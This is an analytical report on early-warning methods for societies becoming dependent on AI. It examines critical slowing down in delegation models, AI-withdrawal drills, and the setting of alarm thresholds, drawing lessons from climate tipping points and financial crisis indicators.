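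Timing is the bigger problem for an early warning. A major review in 2022 put the central estimate of the tipping point for coral reefs at 1.5°C of warming. By the time later assessments lowered it to 1.2°C, the planet had already warmed by more than that. Scientists had warned for decades that reefs were in danger, but a government that had planned to act at 1.5°C would have acted too late.

### What the warnings changed

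The clearest response to these warnings has been more research. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks list several European projects on tipping points and a British programme that has funded 27 more. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £81 million to that programme in 2025. One of the programme's projects combines observations, models and AI to detect tipping in the seas south of Greenland. None of this proves that a particular warning led to the funding, and the European Union had funded work on tipping points before 2023.

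In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) found that none of the latest models showed an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century. But as *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* notes, the IPCC was less confident than in earlier assessments that no such collapse would happen. In 2025 governments agreed that the IPCC's next report on climate science would have a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points.

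Iceland has taken the strongest policy action. In 2025 its National Security Council classed a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation as a security threat, the first time it had done so for a specific climate risk. The decision lets ministries plan together for the effects on food, energy and transport. The Nordic Council of Ministers funded a workshop that October, where about 60 experts assessed how a collapse would affect their societies.

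These measures improve knowledge and preparation but do little to prevent a collapse. The Ditlevsens called for fast cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels instead reached a record in 2025, and the main decision of that year's UN climate conference in Brazil did not mention fossil fuels.

Decades of physical theory and twenty years of dense measurement have produced serious evidence of danger in the Atlantic, but estimates of its timing still differ by centuries. Iceland began planning without waiting for an agreed date. People watching for structural disempowerment have no comparable theory or measurements, so they should not make their response depend on a predicted year.

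## Whether slower recovery could reveal growing dependence on AI

Park and colleagues suggest looking for critical slowing down in measures of human skill as a warning of growing dependence on AI. For example, a busy month might lead an accounting firm to hand more work than usual to AI. If its staff return to their normal habits within weeks this year but need months next year, they may be nearing a point where they would no longer return to them.

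Slowing gives a reliable warning only under certain conditions, and delegation to AI meets few of them.

| Condition | Situation with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two stable states | Models produce them, but nobody has observed them | Doubtful |
| Small, frequent shocks | Outages, price changes and staff absences are common, but a new model can be a large shock | Partly met |
| Slow change in the driver | AI capability changes greatly within months | Violated |
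| A measurable variable | Surveys record AI use, but few record what people can do without it | Doubtful |
| A long record | Monthly data since ChatGPT's release give about 50 readings | Violated |

A failure at one large AI supplier provides limited evidence because it disrupts thousands of organisations at the same moment, which makes it closer to one observation than to thousands.

### Whether there is a single threshold

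Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model how AI might affect people's accumulated knowledge and their ability to reason about new problems, which influence each other. They call irreversible decline "an open empirical question". Their equations also suggest that the warning signal depends on the type of tipping point. With some settings the stable state disappears, as in the flattening valley, while with others it gives way to a permanent cycle of rising and falling ability. Recovery also slows before the cycle begins, but the system swings back and forth as it recovers, so the correlation between successive readings need not rise.

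Researchers who study social change have a broader objection. Drawing on a workshop with 25 experts, Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Social tipping processes for sustainability* that sudden social changes rarely have a single driver comparable to global temperature. Smoking, for example, became less acceptable because of taxes, advertising, government policies and people's wish to conform. People can also deliberately slow or redirect a change that has already begun.

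Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* that a system with several drivers has a tipping line or surface rather than a tipping point. Whether a court can take work back from AI might depend jointly on how good the AI is, how many trained clerks remain and what the law permits. A court with many trained clerks could then safely use AI to an extent that would leave a court with few unable to take the work back.

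Some experiments do find thresholds. *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (Eker, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) cites laboratory studies in which a new norm spread further once 25 to 40 percent of people had adopted it. But adopting a norm is much simpler than running a ministry, and the 36 articles on social tipping that the paper sorts contain mostly narrative accounts and little observational data. Rocha and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which coupled systems tipped without any early warning signal. That is a serious problem here, because the gradual disempowerment thesis is about an economy, a state and a culture that affect one another.

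### What the delegation models predict

If the two stable states do exist, Huang and Vishnoi's equations imply a measurable slowing. They do not calculate it themselves, so the following is an extension of their model that nobody has tested. Near the state of full skill and no delegation, their equation for the delegated share *p* simplifies to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx -\kappa(1-a)^2\,p$$

where *a* is the AI's skill and κ sets how quickly people adjust their delegation. A skilled person who starts delegating a few extra tasks finds that the AI does them worse, and stops. As the AI improves, the difference shrinks and the person takes longer to stop.

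The table uses the paper's default κ of 3. It also assumes that one unit of time in the model is a month, which the paper does not specify.

| AI's skill | Recovery rate | Months to halve excess delegation | Autocorrelation, monthly data | Autocorrelation, annual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 5.8 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 23 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

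The signal starts early in monthly data but barely appears in annual data until the AI's skill reaches 0.8. This is because, below that level, people have almost fully recovered from one year's disturbance by the next survey.

As the AI improves, a smaller loss of skill or increase in delegation is enough to cause lasting dependence. With a decay strength of 2, the saddle point on the boundary between recovery and lasting dependence moves from a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of 0.33 to a skill of 0.9 and a share of 0.05. When the AI's skill is 0.9, an expert whose skill has slipped to 0.9 can therefore delegate only about 5 percent of tasks without becoming dependent. The expert could exceed that share in an ordinary busy month, even though the recovery rate does not reach zero until the AI is perfect.

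Park and colleagues' model has the same problem. Its recovery rate is γ(1−*K*), where *K* is the AI's capability and γ is people's sensitivity to the AI's advantage, so the rate reaches zero when *K* is 1. In their simulation, human capability collapsed when *K* was near 0.85, where the recovery rate was still 30 percent of its value at a *K* of 0.5. Someone who extrapolated the falling rate to zero would have expected the collapse later than it happened.

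Random fluctuations may not be the only cause of this early collapse. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks, so an AI with a *K* of 0.85 outperforms them from the first step. Many may never have been in the stable state whose recovery a monitor would time.

Monitors would do better to track how much people delegate than to test their skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who has lost a tenth of full skill and delegates nothing needs about 11 units of time to regain half of that loss, however good the AI is. In Park and colleagues' model too, the rate at which lost skill returns near the high-skill state does not depend on the AI. The slowing occurs in delegation, so a skill test would detect it only indirectly, if at all.

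A monitor who took fast recovery as a sign of health would be misled about people who already depend on AI. Near Huang and Vishnoi's low-skill state, delegation returns after an interruption at a rate of κ[1−(1−*a*)²]. This rate rises from 2.25 to 2.97 as the AI's skill, *a*, goes from 0.5 to 0.9, so dependent people return to their usual habits faster as AI improves.

### AI improves faster than the data arrive

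These recovery rates are based on the assumption that the AI stays the same while people recover, but AI can improve quickly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 percent on the standard setup. An annual survey would have produced at most one reading in that time.

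A score on one test does not translate directly into *a* or *K*. But Park and colleagues' average score on professional tests rises from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.86 for GPT-4. In their model, that one-generation increase would cut the recovery rate by two-thirds.

Measuring the slowing would take much longer than that. When the AI's skill increases from 0.5 to 0.7 in the table above, the monthly autocorrelation rises from 0.47 to 0.76. A monitor would need more than nine years of data, with about 56 monthly readings before the change and 56 after it, for that rise to reach twice its standard error. The AI would also have to stay the same within each period. Continuous records from software logs would shorten each period only to about three years, because the monitor has to see people recover from enough separate disturbances. Following a hundred offices at once would help far more, provided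 that each office had its own disturbances rather than sharing the same outage.

### A trial of the method on students

The largest application to people so far concerns schoolwork. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.67 million attempts at mathematics problems by 9,401 students who used a learning platform in Germany and the Netherlands but stopped before finishing. For each student, they calculated six indicators, including autocorrelation and standard deviation. They counted a warning when an indicator was more than two standard deviations from its earlier average at two or more successive points. 88.2 percent of the students showed a warning.

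That figure is much less impressive than it sounds. The study describes its sample as students who dropped out, so nobody can tell how often the same warnings would appear among students who stayed. Also, two of the six indicators are the same measurement, because the study defines the return rate as one minus the autocorrelation.

Of the warnings, 78 percent came in the second half of students' activity, which Saqr and colleagues take as further evidence. But the method used a window of 50 problems and gave almost no warnings before a student had solved that many, and the average student solved 178. If the warnings had been spread evenly over the remaining problems, about 69 percent would still have come in the second half.

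The warnings also did not show whether a student would improve or decline. Among 1,021 students whose warnings came only in the first half, 59 percent scored better afterwards. Saqr and colleagues acknowledge that a student may struggle just before a breakthrough, and that students and teachers who see a warning may change their behaviour. An office reorganising its work around AI could likewise become erratic for a while and end up with more capable staff.

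### Taking the AI away and timing the recovery

Monitors can avoid most of these problems by taking the AI away and measuring how much performance falls and how quickly people make up the loss by other means. They can do this without knowing whether two stable states exist or where a threshold lies.

Italy provided an early test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses public records of over 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the daily work of software developers in Italy with that of developers in Austria, France and Spain. It covers the four working days before the ban and the four after it began.

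Less experienced Italian developers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work also rose. The effect then shrank. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, but they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. One explanation is that ChatGPT at the time gave beginners faulty code that they could not correct.

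The choice of measure can change the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that developers affiliated with an organisation became about 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered quickly. A reader of that version alone would have concluded that the ban hurt productivity.

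The ban was also easy to avoid. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that some developers may never have used ChatGPT, and *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that the study period was short. A quick recovery could therefore mean that people worked well without AI or that they found another way to use it. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people had used it long enough to lose skills. The results are more useful as a baseline for later interruptions than as evidence about dependence today.

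Later studies of interruptions are smaller or less systematic. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a study in which ten frequent users kept diaries during four days without language models. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* analyses Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and finds emotional attachment as well as practical reliance. Diaries can show which tasks people struggle with, but ten people are too few to estimate a recovery time. People who post about an outage are probably among those it bothered most.

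All of this evidence concerns individuals. A programmer who loses access to ChatGPT can search a forum or ask a colleague, but an institution that loses its AI also depends on its staff, records and legal authority. In a short outage, a benefits office can let cases pile up and process them when the AI returns, so its monthly output may look normal even if nobody there could have done the work without it.

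A planned drill could test the institution itself. Suppose a tax office normally closes 100 cases a day. On the first day without AI it closes 60, and four days later it closes 80, recovering half of the shortfall. If a drill the following year starts at 40 cases and takes eight days to reach 70, the office has become more dependent on AI. It loses more output at first and takes longer to recover half of the loss.

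For a fair comparison, the organisers should choose at random which offices go without AI and when, and give them the same mix of cases as offices that keep it. They should block substitute tools, which Italy did not do, and count errors as well as closed cases. Results from the first day alone are a poor measure of lost skill, because staff who had planned their work around AI may just be disorganised.

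The drill also has to be long enough. In Park and colleagues' model, with baseline settings and no AI, people need about 13 time steps to go from a capability of 0.05 to 0.10, but only about 4 to go from 0.45 to 0.50. In a short drill, a slow recovery could therefore look like no recovery. Park and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that regaining half of full capability from nothing takes about 2,000 time steps, since their equation gives about 92.

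Between drills, monitors could follow Huang and Vishnoi's proposal to record the share of tasks that people delegate, test their unaided skill on randomly chosen tasks, and use both measures to estimate where the boundary between the two outcomes lies. If their model is right, people who start on opposite sides of that boundary will diverge, even if their skills were similar at first. If everyone instead settles at similar levels of skill and delegation, there is probably no such boundary.

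Drills also give people practice, which complicates the measurement. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots regularly fly by hand. In Park and colleagues' simulation with a *K* of 0.9, making AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised people's capability from 0.13 to 0.35. Offices that hold regular drills may therefore stay more capable than others, and their results would make the whole public service look less dependent than it is. Monitors would need to include some offices that have never worked without AI before.

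## Setting a trigger level when alarms can be wrong

A drill may show that an office keeps 60 percent of its normal output without AI, but somebody still has to decide whether that is low enough to act on. A trigger that is too sensitive will set off unnecessary responses, while one that is not sensitive enough may set off a response too late. Where similar events have happened before, monitors can count past errors and use them to set the trigger. For structural disempowerment, they have to work backwards from the outcome they want to avoid instead.

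### Counting past errors

Banking crises have happened often enough to measure how well an alarm predicts them, and *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises* (Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine, 2021) uses the standard measures. The *hit rate* is the share of events that an alarm preceded. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of uneventful periods in which the alarm sounded. Dividing the false-alarm rate by the hit rate gives the *noise-to-signal ratio*, which should be as low as possible.

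A more sensitive threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Researchers can plot one against the other for every possible threshold, and the area under the curve is the AUC. The AUC lets them compare indicators without choosing a threshold, but Beltran and colleagues point out that it includes thresholds no policymaker would accept, such as those that miss most crises. The AUC can also make a useless model look predictive. In *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) simulated events unrelated to the indicators. The AUC was still significantly above 0.5 in all three of their samples, because they tested the model on the same data they had fitted it to.

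A good noise-to-signal ratio can be misleading when events are rare. Suppose that records cover 1,000 years across many countries, and an event followed in 50 of them. An indicator with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25, but it gives these results:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |

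An event follows only 40 of the 230 alarms, or 17 percent. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 19 times as many years without an event as years with one.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Whether 17 percent is high enough depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting leads to a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, and waiting leads to a miss with probability *p*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

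$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a real danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, people should act when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 20 percent. If a miss is 19 times as bad, they should act above 5 percent.

If a missed event is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the indicator in the table is worth using even though most of its alarms are false. Counting each false alarm as a loss of 1, acting on every alarm loses 190 from false alarms and 190 from the ten missed events, or 380 in total. Never acting loses 950, and so does acting every year. But if events occurred in only 1 percent of years, about 4 percent of the indicator's alarms would be correct. That is below the 5 percent at which acting on an alarm breaks even, so ignoring the indicator would lead to a smaller loss, even though its noise-to-signal ratio would still be 0.25.

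Choosing the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio can also produce an alarm that rarely sounds. An alarm that catches 10 percent of events and sounds in 1 percent of uneventful years has a better ratio, 0.1, but it misses 45 of the 50 events, and its total loss is about 865.

The loss from a miss should be counted as only the harm that a response would have prevented, minus the cost of that response. Suppose a response costs 1 and prevents harm worth 20. The loss from a miss is then 19, and responding is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is right exceeds 5 percent. If a late alarm halves the harm the response can prevent, the probability has to exceed 10 percent. After the point of no return, a response that can no longer prevent any harm isn't worth its cost at any probability.

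Giving more weight to false alarms can raise a trigger level considerably. Beltran and colleagues study the credit gap, which measures how far private credit, as a share of GDP, exceeds its long-run trend. When they weighted the false-alarm rate and the share of missed crises equally, one common way of estimating the trend gave a best threshold of 8.7 percentage points of GDP. When they gave false alarms more weight, the best threshold was between 12 and 14 points with every method they tried. It rose no further because they also required the indicator to catch at least two-thirds of crises.

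In the table above, weighting the two error rates equally treats one miss as being as bad as 19 false alarms. Each miss adds 1/50 to the miss rate, while each false alarm adds only 1/950 to the false alarm rate.

### Working backwards from the point of no return

The cost rule needs a probability, and nobody can estimate the probability of structural disempowerment from past cases. Monitors can instead start from a floor, the lowest value of an indicator from which people could still recover, and work out how early they would have to act to stay above it:

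$$\text{trigger} = \text{floor} + (\text{annual decline} \times \text{years of delay}) + \text{margin}$$

Suppose an index of tax offices' ability to work without AI starts at 100 and falls by 3 points a year, and the floor is 40. Detecting the decline takes two years, passing a law takes one, and hiring and training auditors takes three. The index falls 18 points in those six years. With a margin of 5 points for error, the trigger is 40 + 18 + 5 = 63. The index would reach the trigger after about 12 years and the floor after 20.

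London's flood planners similarly count back from a date. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the long-term option for the Thames Barrier, which might be a new barrier, has to be working by 2070. The agency moved the deadline for choosing that option from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also brought forward the raising of flood defences in inner London by 15 years, to 2050, because sea levels are rising faster.

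The tax-office trigger also depends on whether the decline accelerates. If the index falls by 3 points in the first year after the trigger, 4 in the second and so on, it loses 33 points in six years, so the trigger should be 78. If officials kept it at 63, the index would drop below the floor in the fifth year, before the new auditors were ready. Shortening the delay helps most when the decline is accelerating. Cutting it from six years to three lowers the trigger from 63 to 54 if the decline is steady, but from 78 to 57 if it accelerates.

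The margin also has to cover measurement error. If each reading has a standard error of 3 points, about 95 percent of readings will overstate the index by less than 5 points or not at all, so a margin of 5 is just enough to cover them. That leaves no room for a decline that speeds up or a law that takes longer than planned.

The floor is usually the least certain part of the calculation. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50, the trigger could be anywhere from 53 to 73. In that case, officials who accept a 5 percent risk that the true floor is higher than the one they use should set the floor at 49, which gives a trigger of 72.

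The index might already be at 70 when monitoring begins. Officials would then have to respond immediately or shorten the delay, for instance by drafting the law in advance. A coastal strategy for Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, provides for this kind of preparation. Traverse Environmental's *Thresholds process paper* (2022) defines a "signal" that comes before the trigger and warns planners that a decision is approaching.

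### How far forecasts of AI have been wrong

The annual decline in this calculation is a forecast, and most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

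Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most forecasters, but expected it to score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one of those, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

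Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts were close on most tests of AI ability but far off on AI's wider effects.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
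| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

An earlier review on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

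Monitors should therefore allow more for AI improving faster than expected than for it improving more slowly. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, so doubling the expected change is a reasonable test for a trigger that depends on AI's abilities or sales. Doubling is harder to justify in the tax-office example, where a decline of 6 points a year would put the trigger at 81. That index measures what officials can do unaided, and there is much less evidence that forecasters underestimate social changes of this kind. Doubling the expected change for every indicator would cause many unnecessary alarms.

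The evidence for a large margin also comes from a short period in which many forecasters made the same mistake. Todd attributes much of the error to doubts in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Todd's later forecasts assumed it would continue and were more accurate. Monitors who already use the faster trend shouldn't add the whole margin, because the trend already corrects part of that error.

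### Choosing the floor

Experts can estimate a floor quickly, but they may all rely on the same weak evidence. They may also correct their estimates too late, as happened with the tipping point for coral reefs. Monitors should ask experts for a range and publish their disagreement, because an average would hide the possibility that the floor is high.

Models make their assumptions explicit, but small changes in those assumptions can change the floor a lot. In Battu's model of organisations, for example, the floor is several times higher for an organisation that halves its AI use than for one that ends it. A drill gives more direct evidence. It can show that an office with 20 experienced auditors copes without AI and one with ten does not, but not whether the smaller office could rebuild its staff over several years.

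Courts can enforce legal minimums, but legislators often write them for other purposes. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. It does not specify how many officials must still be able to decide a case themselves, so an agency could formally comply even as its officials lose that ability.

Public deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly, is better suited to deciding how much risk to accept. Members of the public can decide whether a miss is 4 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a question on which experts have no special authority, but they can't determine how many auditors it takes to train a new generation. A sensible approach is to estimate the floor from drills and models, let the public choose the acceptable risk, and put the result into law.

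### Fixed rules and guided discretion

Once officials have chosen a trigger, they can bind themselves to act on it or treat it as advice. Economists call the second approach guided discretion. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommends that regulators use credit gaps to help decide how much extra capital banks must hold, but leaves room for judgement.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz argue for fixing the threshold in advance, based only on how harmful a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. Researchers more often choose the threshold that would have worked best on past data and recalculate it as new data arrive. An alarm can then start or stop because the threshold has moved, even if the danger has not changed. In simulations, thresholds fixed in advance did better on average on new data, but the difference was usually not statistically significant. Beltran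 and colleagues found that recalculated thresholds stayed fairly stable with three of their five methods. Fixing the threshold therefore improves accuracy only modestly, and the better argument for doing so is that everyone can see why an alarm has sounded.

A fixed rule is also harder to evade. A finance ministry that has already spent the savings from AI has a strong incentive to dismiss a worrying reading as a special case. However, a fixed rule can also force a response when a reading really is a special case. It might have done so when the US Census Bureau's figures on AI adoption jumped only because the survey question had changed.

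One compromise is to start the response automatically unless a named body publishes its reasons for an exception within, say, 60 days. The exception should expire after a year, so that officials have to justify it again with new data. In London, the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* also allows changes to the timetable after regular monitoring reviews. But a flexible plan can become an excuse for delay. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues stress in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* that such plans depend on making sure people act when necessary, as well as on detecting change.

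### Whether irreversible harm justifies any false alarm

Even if disempowerment would be permanent, there can be too many false alarms. Accepting any number of them would mean treating a miss as infinitely bad, which lowers the required probability in the cost rule to zero. People should then respond whatever the indicators show, so monitoring them would be pointless. The same reasoning would also justify any measure against any other permanent harm, however unlikely, including harms that AI might help to prevent.

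False alarms can cause harm. Beltran and colleagues note that a false warning of a banking crisis can lead regulators to restrict credit and slow the economy. Withdrawing AI after a false alarm could also hurt people. Inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found polyps more often with AI than before they had it, so banning the software might leave some patients with undetected polyps.

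Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore a correct one. Sarlin and von Schweinitz count loss of reputation among the costs of false alarms. In the example with 230 alarms, suppose officials become so sceptical that they act on only half of them, chosen at random. They respond to 20 of the 50 events instead of 40, and the total cost rises from 380 to 665. So even someone who cares only about preventing irreversible harm should want to limit false alarms.

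The argument from irreversibility justifies cheap precautions on very weak evidence. A precaution that costs a thousandth as much as the harm it would prevent is worth taking if the probability of that harm exceeds 0.1 percent. Paying a few auditors to keep working without AI might meet that test, even when the evidence is far too weak to justify removing AI from every tax office.

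## How financial early-warning systems have performed

Finance is the field where early warnings have had the best chance of working. It has many past crises to study and decades of official data on exchange rates, reserves and lending. Some institutions are also responsible for acting on warnings. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and regulators can make banks hold more capital.

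### Predicting currency crises

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's currency faster than its central bank can comfortably support it. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart developed the best-known method of warning of such crises in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998). They combined the monthly fall in the exchange rate and the monthly loss of foreign reserves into an index, and counted a crisis whenever the index was more than three standard deviations above its mean. Because the index includes reserves, it also registers attacks on the currency that the central bank fought off by spending reserves.

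They then tested 15 indicators, such as exports, share prices and bank deposits. An indicator signals a crisis within the next 24 months when it passes a threshold. Credit growth that is normal in one country may be extreme in another, so the threshold is a percentile of each country's own history. For example, credit growth might give a signal whenever it is among the highest 20 percent of readings for that country. For each indicator, they chose the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio and used it for every country. The best performers were exports, output, share prices, the money supply relative to reserves, and the real exchange rate relative to its trend. (The real exchange rate allows for inflation, so it shows whether a country's goods have become expensive abroad.)

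Two of those five did badly when Berg and Pattillo repeated the exercise in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), using a different set of countries and data from 1970 to April 1995. An indicator with a ratio above 1 signals more often in quiet times than before crises. The last column compares the chance of a crisis after a signal with the average chance.

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Change in chance of a crisis |
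|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate relative to trend | 0.25 | +29 points |
| Growth of money supply relative to reserves | 0.39 | +17 points |
| Growth of reserves | 0.44 | +15 points |
| Growth of exports | 0.60 | +9 points |
| Growth of credit relative to GDP | 0.78 | +4 points |
| Growth of industrial production | 1.14 | −2 points |
| Growth of share prices | 1.59 | −6 points |

IMF economists Berg and Pattillo examined how well the method would have warned of the Asian crisis of 1997. A forecaster in April 1997 could have set the thresholds only with readings up to April 1995, because it was too early to tell whether later readings would be followed by a crisis within 24 months. A long warning window therefore makes the most recent data unusable for setting thresholds.

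A combined index of the indicators gave the less noisy ones more weight and raised an alarm when the estimated probability of a crisis exceeded 25 percent. Of 460 later monthly readings, 122 came within 24 months before a crisis. The index raised 83 alarms, of which 31 were correct. It caught 25 percent of the pre-crisis readings, and 63 percent of its alarms were false. With a cutoff of 50 percent, five of its six alarms were correct, but it missed the other 117 pre-crisis readings.

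The method still did better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37 percent of the alarms and 24 percent of the readings that raised no alarm. Berg and Pattillo report that this difference is statistically significant, but they probably overstate the significance, because successive months in one country share nearly the same 24-month window and so are not independent evidence. The method was better at ranking countries by how severely the 1997 crisis would affect them, and explained 28 percent of the variation in the actual ranking.

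Two of the models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts. One of these had used weak banks, overvalued currencies and low reserves to explain most of the pattern of currency crises that followed Mexico's in 1994. *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises* (Berg and Pattillo, 2000) describes a newer model that gave fairly strong warnings for Korea, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, though not for the Philippines. But economists had thought of one of its five variables, short-term foreign debt relative to reserves, largely because of the Asian crisis. That variable was the key one for Korea and Indonesia, so the model's success there is little evidence of how it would have done beforehand. Currency traders gave no warning either, as their expectations of a devaluation did not rise in the months just before the Mexican and Thai currencies collapsed.

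Forecasts made before the outcome are a fairer test. IMF staff began tracking several models in 1999, and *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reviewed the results. One long-horizon model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on a second long-horizon model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from private firms generally did poorly. This fits the earlier finding that models are better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when a crisis will occur.

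### Who suffered in 2008

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried to explain after the fact why the crisis had hit some countries harder than others in a sample of 107. This is easier than predicting when a crisis will happen. They measured severity by combining the changes in each country's GDP, share prices, credit rating and exchange rate. They then used data from 2006 or earlier to test more than 60 possible causes, including house prices, bank lending and the quality of regulation.

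Only the rise in share prices before the crisis reliably predicted its severity. This result may be partly circular, because a fall in share prices was one of the measures of severity, and shares that had risen the most had the furthest to fall. An update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2011), again found few reliable indicators, although countries with current account surpluses, which earn more abroad than they spend there, seemed better protected from the slowdown.

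Later researchers had more success with a narrower question. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) used data on 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies since 1970 to estimate the probability that a crisis would begin 5 to 12 quarters later. Its best model, using only earlier data, would have warned many countries of the 2007–2008 crisis. The model's most important predictors were current account deficits, credit, house prices and investment. The estimated probability averaged about 9.5 percent, and was 3.8 percentage points higher when credit was one standard deviation further above its trend.

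These results are compatible with Rose and Spiegel's. Beutel and colleagues left out crises that came entirely from abroad, because a model based on domestic data could not have foreseen them. Rose and Spiegel included every kind of damage but did not model the links between countries. A country whose banks had bought American mortgage securities could suffer badly without a lending boom of its own. Credit growth therefore helps to identify countries where a domestic crisis is building, but is much less useful for identifying those that will be hurt by a crisis abroad.

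### The credit gap and the capital buffer

Because lending booms so often come before banking crises, regulators need to decide how much lending is too much. The usual measure is the credit gap, which Beltran and colleagues studied. The standard way to calculate its slow-moving trend, called the Hodrick-Prescott filter, finds the trend τ that minimises

$$\sum_t (c_t-\tau_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \left[(\tau_{t+1}-\tau_t)-(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})\right]^2$$

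where *c* is credit to households and non-financial companies as a share of GDP. The first sum penalises a trend that strays from the data, and the second penalises one that bends. A larger λ makes the trend smoother. Researchers studying ordinary business cycles with quarterly data use a λ of 1,600. As Drehmann and Yetman (2021) explain in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, credit cycles last about four times as long, and the rule for converting between them multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio. This gives about 400,000.

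The Basel Committee's guidance links the gap to a *countercyclical capital buffer*. This is extra capital that banks must have when lending is booming, and that regulators can release in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The guide for the buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily), is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points of GDP and 2.5 when it is above 10. In between, it is

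$$\text{buffer} = 2.5 \times \frac{\text{gap}-2}{8}$$

If credit is 158 percent of GDP and its trend is 152 percent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 percent of risk-weighted assets. A bank with 100 billion euros of these assets would need another 1.25 billion euros of capital.

The credit-to-GDP gap is informative but often wrong. In data on 41 economies from 1970 to 2017, Drehmann and Yetman found that about 30 percent of its signals were incorrect, so a regulator who followed it mechanically would be wrong in roughly three years out of ten. Other ways of calculating the trend made little practical difference, and the best of them gave one more correct quarter per decade.

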